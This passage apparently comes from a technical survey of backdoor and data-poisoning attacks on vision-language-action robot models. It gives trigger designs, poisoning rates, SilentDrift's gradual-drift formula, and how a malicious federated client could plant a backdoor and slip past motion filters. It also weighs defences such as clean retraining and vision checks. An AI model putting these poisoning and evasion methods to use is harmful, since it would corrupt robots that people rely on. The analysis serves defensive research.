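ForgeVLA's aggregation rule needs the length and direction of each client's update, but secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates. Zhou and colleagues therefore can't be right that secure aggregation can be added without changing the core algorithm.

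### Backdoors in models trained in one place

The attacker in *BadVLA* (2025) is a company that trains a model for a customer. It teaches the model to recognise a visual trigger separately from the robot's tasks. When the trigger appears, the robot acts wrongly, but not in a specific way chosen by the attacker. According to *AttackVLA* (2025), the trigger can be digital or physical. TabVLA makes the robot open its gripper whenever it sees the trigger. GoBA sends the robot to the wrong object or destination, and BackdoorVLA, introduced in *AttackVLA*, aims to make the robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. DropVLA is among the attacks that disrupt a task or manipulate single actions. State Backdoor works through the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, instead of the camera image.

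A few poisoned training episodes can be enough to disable a robot. In a test of the open-source model smolVLA on a real pick-and-place task, the trigger was a word in the instruction. Adding three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones cut success with the trigger word to zero, and the arm locked into a fixed position. A single poisoned episode cut success to 6.7%, although the arm still moved. Without the trigger word, the robot succeeded about half the time regardless of the number of poisoned episodes. The word came at the start of the poisoned training instructions, but it also worked in the middle and at the end.

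Making a robot carry out a different task is much harder. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on four VLA models in the LIBERO simulator, with 1% of demonstrations poisoned. Each table cell gives the percentage of triggered runs in which the robot failed at its instructed task, then the percentage in which it completed the attacker's task.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
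|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 32.3 / 0 | 5.8 / 0 | 8.7 / 0 | 5.9 / 0 |
| BadVLA | 91.2 / – | 75.9 / – | 72.4 / – | 66.7 / – |
| GoBA | 94.2 / 7.7 | 79.5 / 17.2 | 73.3 / 13.3 | 73.9 / 13.9 |
| BackdoorVLA | 93.7 / 10.6 | 70.3 / 16.8 | 74.8 / 17.9 | 72.3 / 16.6 |
| Huang and colleagues | 98.8 / 75.3 | 94.7 / 79.0 | 91.1 / 78.3 | 89.1 / 80.3 |

The older attacks nearly always brought the arm to the trigger object but failed later. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, the share of runs still on course fell by 50 percentage points between lifting the object and letting go of it. An attack success rate that counts only disruption would not have shown these later failures.

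### Drifting by a millimetre per step

*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes the arm miss by a small distance. This looks like an ordinary failure, whereas a sudden wrong movement is easy to spot in a recording. The backdoor exploits *action chunking*, in which the model plans a sequence of movements from a single observation. If each movement is relative to the last position, the errors add up, so an error of 1 mm per step becomes 5 cm after 50 steps. The robot can't correct itself during the sequence because it takes no new picture until the end.

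To avoid a jerk at the start, Xu and colleagues let the extra movement grow gradually:

$$\delta_t = \alpha\, d\, S(\tau), \qquad S(\tau) = 6\tau^5 - 15\tau^4 + 10\tau^3$$

Here $d$ is the direction of the drift, $\alpha$ sets its size, and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 over the poisoned stretch. The curve $S$ rises from 0 to 1 and averages one half, so with a maximum drift of 1 mm per step, the arm ends up 2.5 cm off after 50 steps. The attacker poisons only the final approach to the object and adds a visual trigger to the images from that stretch. With under 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time on LIBERO, and the model still completed 95.3% of its ordinary tasks.

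The recordings may be less smooth than Xu and colleagues claim. They say the extra motion starts and ends with zero velocity and acceleration, but the printed algorithm adds $S$ to the movement at each step, not to the position. The extra movement is therefore largest at the last poisoned step, and if the recording continues, it drops to zero at the next. A filter for sudden changes might detect this jump. Adding the slope of $S$ instead would make the end smooth too.

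Someone must also show the trigger just as the gripper nears the object. Xu and colleagues describe a system that tracks the distance between gripper and object and switches the trigger on, which is easy in a simulator. In a kitchen, it would require access to the camera feed or a display in view of the robot.

How far the drift builds up depends on how the robot is controlled. In RoboFL's tests on the RLBench simulator, the robot adds each movement to its current position, but it executes only eight movements before taking a new observation, so an error of 1 mm per step adds up to 8 mm. RoboFL's real arm executes 50 actions at a time, but each action is an absolute target, so errors don't add up, and an attacker would have to shift the targets themselves by centimetres.

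### One demonstration in a hundred

Huang and colleagues used a three-dimensional object as the trigger. When it is on the table, the robot should ignore its instruction, pick up the object and put it on a plate. They prepared the attack in two stages:

1. They kept the model fixed and adjusted the object's texture, size and position in rendered images. The aim was to draw the model's attention to the object and away from the one named in the instruction, and to make the attacker's actions more likely.
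2. They trained one adapter on the clean demonstrations and another on the poisoned ones, corrected the second where it would have harmed ordinary behaviour, and merged both into the model's weights.

On one LIBERO task set with OpenVLA-OFT, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of runs. The rate was 20.4% with the second stage alone and an unadjusted object, and 68.8% with the adjusted object and one ordinary adapter for all the data.

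A client in a federation could carry out the first stage because it receives the model's weights. It could also train separate adapters on its own machine. But it could not control how the server merges its update with those of other clients, whereas Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process.

They also tested the backdoor on a real arm, using a model based on $\pi_{0.5}$ and four tasks. Each task had 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones, and the trigger was a blue cup. The arm put the cup on the plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its instructed task in 72 of 80. The failure count overstates the backdoor's effect, since the same model also failed in 40% of trials without the cup. Huang and colleagues did not report how an unattacked model behaved on the real arm with the cup in view.

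A blue cup is also a common object, so in a federation of homes, some honest clients' recordings would probably work against this backdoor.

### Can a finished model be cleaned or watched?

Further training on clean demonstrations weakened the backdoor but did not remove it when Huang and colleagues tested this on the OpenVLA-OFT model, where the attack had succeeded in 86.4% of runs. The robot still completed the attacker's task in 77.4% of runs after 1,000 steps of clean training, and in 73.4% after 5,000 steps. Ordinary success fell from 95.2% to 90.2% over the 5,000 steps, so part of the drop in the attack's success may just be a loss of general skill. The attack's success rate was 75.2% when the camera images were compressed and 72.6% when they were blurred.

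RoboFL's server trains the experts on its own data for up to 500 steps per round, which is a form of cleaning. Judging by these results, that would weaken a backdoor only slightly, and a malicious client overwrites its expert with a new backdoored copy in the next round. Because the experts are kept separate, an operator could switch them off one at a time to find the client responsible if robots in the field began to misbehave. Deleting that client's expert would not clean the model, because the merged adapter would already have carried some of the backdoor into the other experts.

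An operator can also check the robot's movements as it works. Standard filters flag excessive speed, acceleration or jerk, so they would catch a gripper that suddenly opens at full speed. They are unlikely to detect Huang and colleagues' backdoor, which makes the arm perform a normal pick-and-place movement with the wrong object.

A separate vision system could compare the object that the gripper approaches with the one in the instruction. Since even the weaker attacks nearly always brought the arm to the trigger object, this check could detect the attack before the arm touched anything. The vision system would have to come from outside the federation, or the same attacker might corrupt it. It would also miss SilentDrift, because in that attack the arm goes to the right object but stops a few centimetres away.

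Taking pictures more often would help limit drift. If the robot executed ten planned actions instead of 50 before taking a new picture, an error of 1 mm per step could grow to only 1 cm before the model could correct it. If the trigger were still in view, though, the drift would start again. Huang and colleagues tested none of these checks on movement.

### From pooled demonstrations to fifty clients

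Suppose 50 clients with equal amounts of data train a VLA model together, and one is malicious. That client holds 2% of the demonstrations, so by poisoning half of its own it can poison 1% of the total, which was enough for the attack by Huang and colleagues to succeed. If the federation had 320 episodes, as in the smolVLA test, each client would hold about six. In that test, one poisoned episode nearly disabled the robot.

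These percentages describe pooled training, where one optimiser uses all the data. In a federation, the malicious client's whole update counts for 2% of the average. In the single-weight model, a backdoor weight then settles at 0.67 if honest training reduces it by 1% a round, and at 0.17 if the reduction is 10%. At 1%, it reaches only 0.30 after 20 rounds (ForgeVLA's default) and 0.64 after 100 (the number used in RoboFL).

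The pull can be estimated roughly from the clean-training results. RoboFL's clients train for 500 steps per round on its largest benchmark, so 1,000 steps correspond to two rounds and 5,000 to ten. If the backdoor's success rate behaved like a single weight, Huang and colleagues' figures would imply a pull of about 5% a round at first and 0.7% later. One client among 50 would then bring the weight to between 0.28 and 0.76. A success rate doesn't behave like a weight, and the models and training settings differ, so the range shows only that dilution alone can't be relied on to protect the model. Researchers have simulated federations of four to ten clients, where one attacker's share is at least five times larger than it would be among 50.

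Local training may help the attacker. Huang and colleagues found that clean and poisoned demonstrations pushed the weights in conflicting directions in 68% of their comparisons, and that the far more numerous clean ones tended to outweigh the poisoned ones. A malicious client can train on as many poisoned demonstrations as it likes, so its local model learns the backdoor thoroughly, but the conflict returns when the server averages the clients' updates.

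It is less clear whether the backdoor would carry over to other tasks. Huang and colleagues poisoned demonstrations of every task on their real arm. A client that only stacks cups can teach the model to grab a marked object while stacking cups, but a robot pouring water in another laboratory might not react to that object. RoboFL would probably make the backdoor less likely to carry over, because its router learns to use different experts for different inputs.

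ForgeVLA also has an obstacle to poisoning that Zhou and colleagues did not intend as a defence. Its classifier assigns each recording an instruction based on the images and actions. If an altered recording shows the arm picking up a cup instead of a bowl, the classifier may label it "pick up the cup", which makes it a correctly labelled example. A trigger word like the one in the smolVLA test could not get through the classifier, because the list of instructions is fixed. An attacker who controls the client's software can avoid both problems by writing his own labels. One who can only alter recordings would do better to add a small drift to the arm's movement, since the arm still reaches for the right object and the label stays the same.
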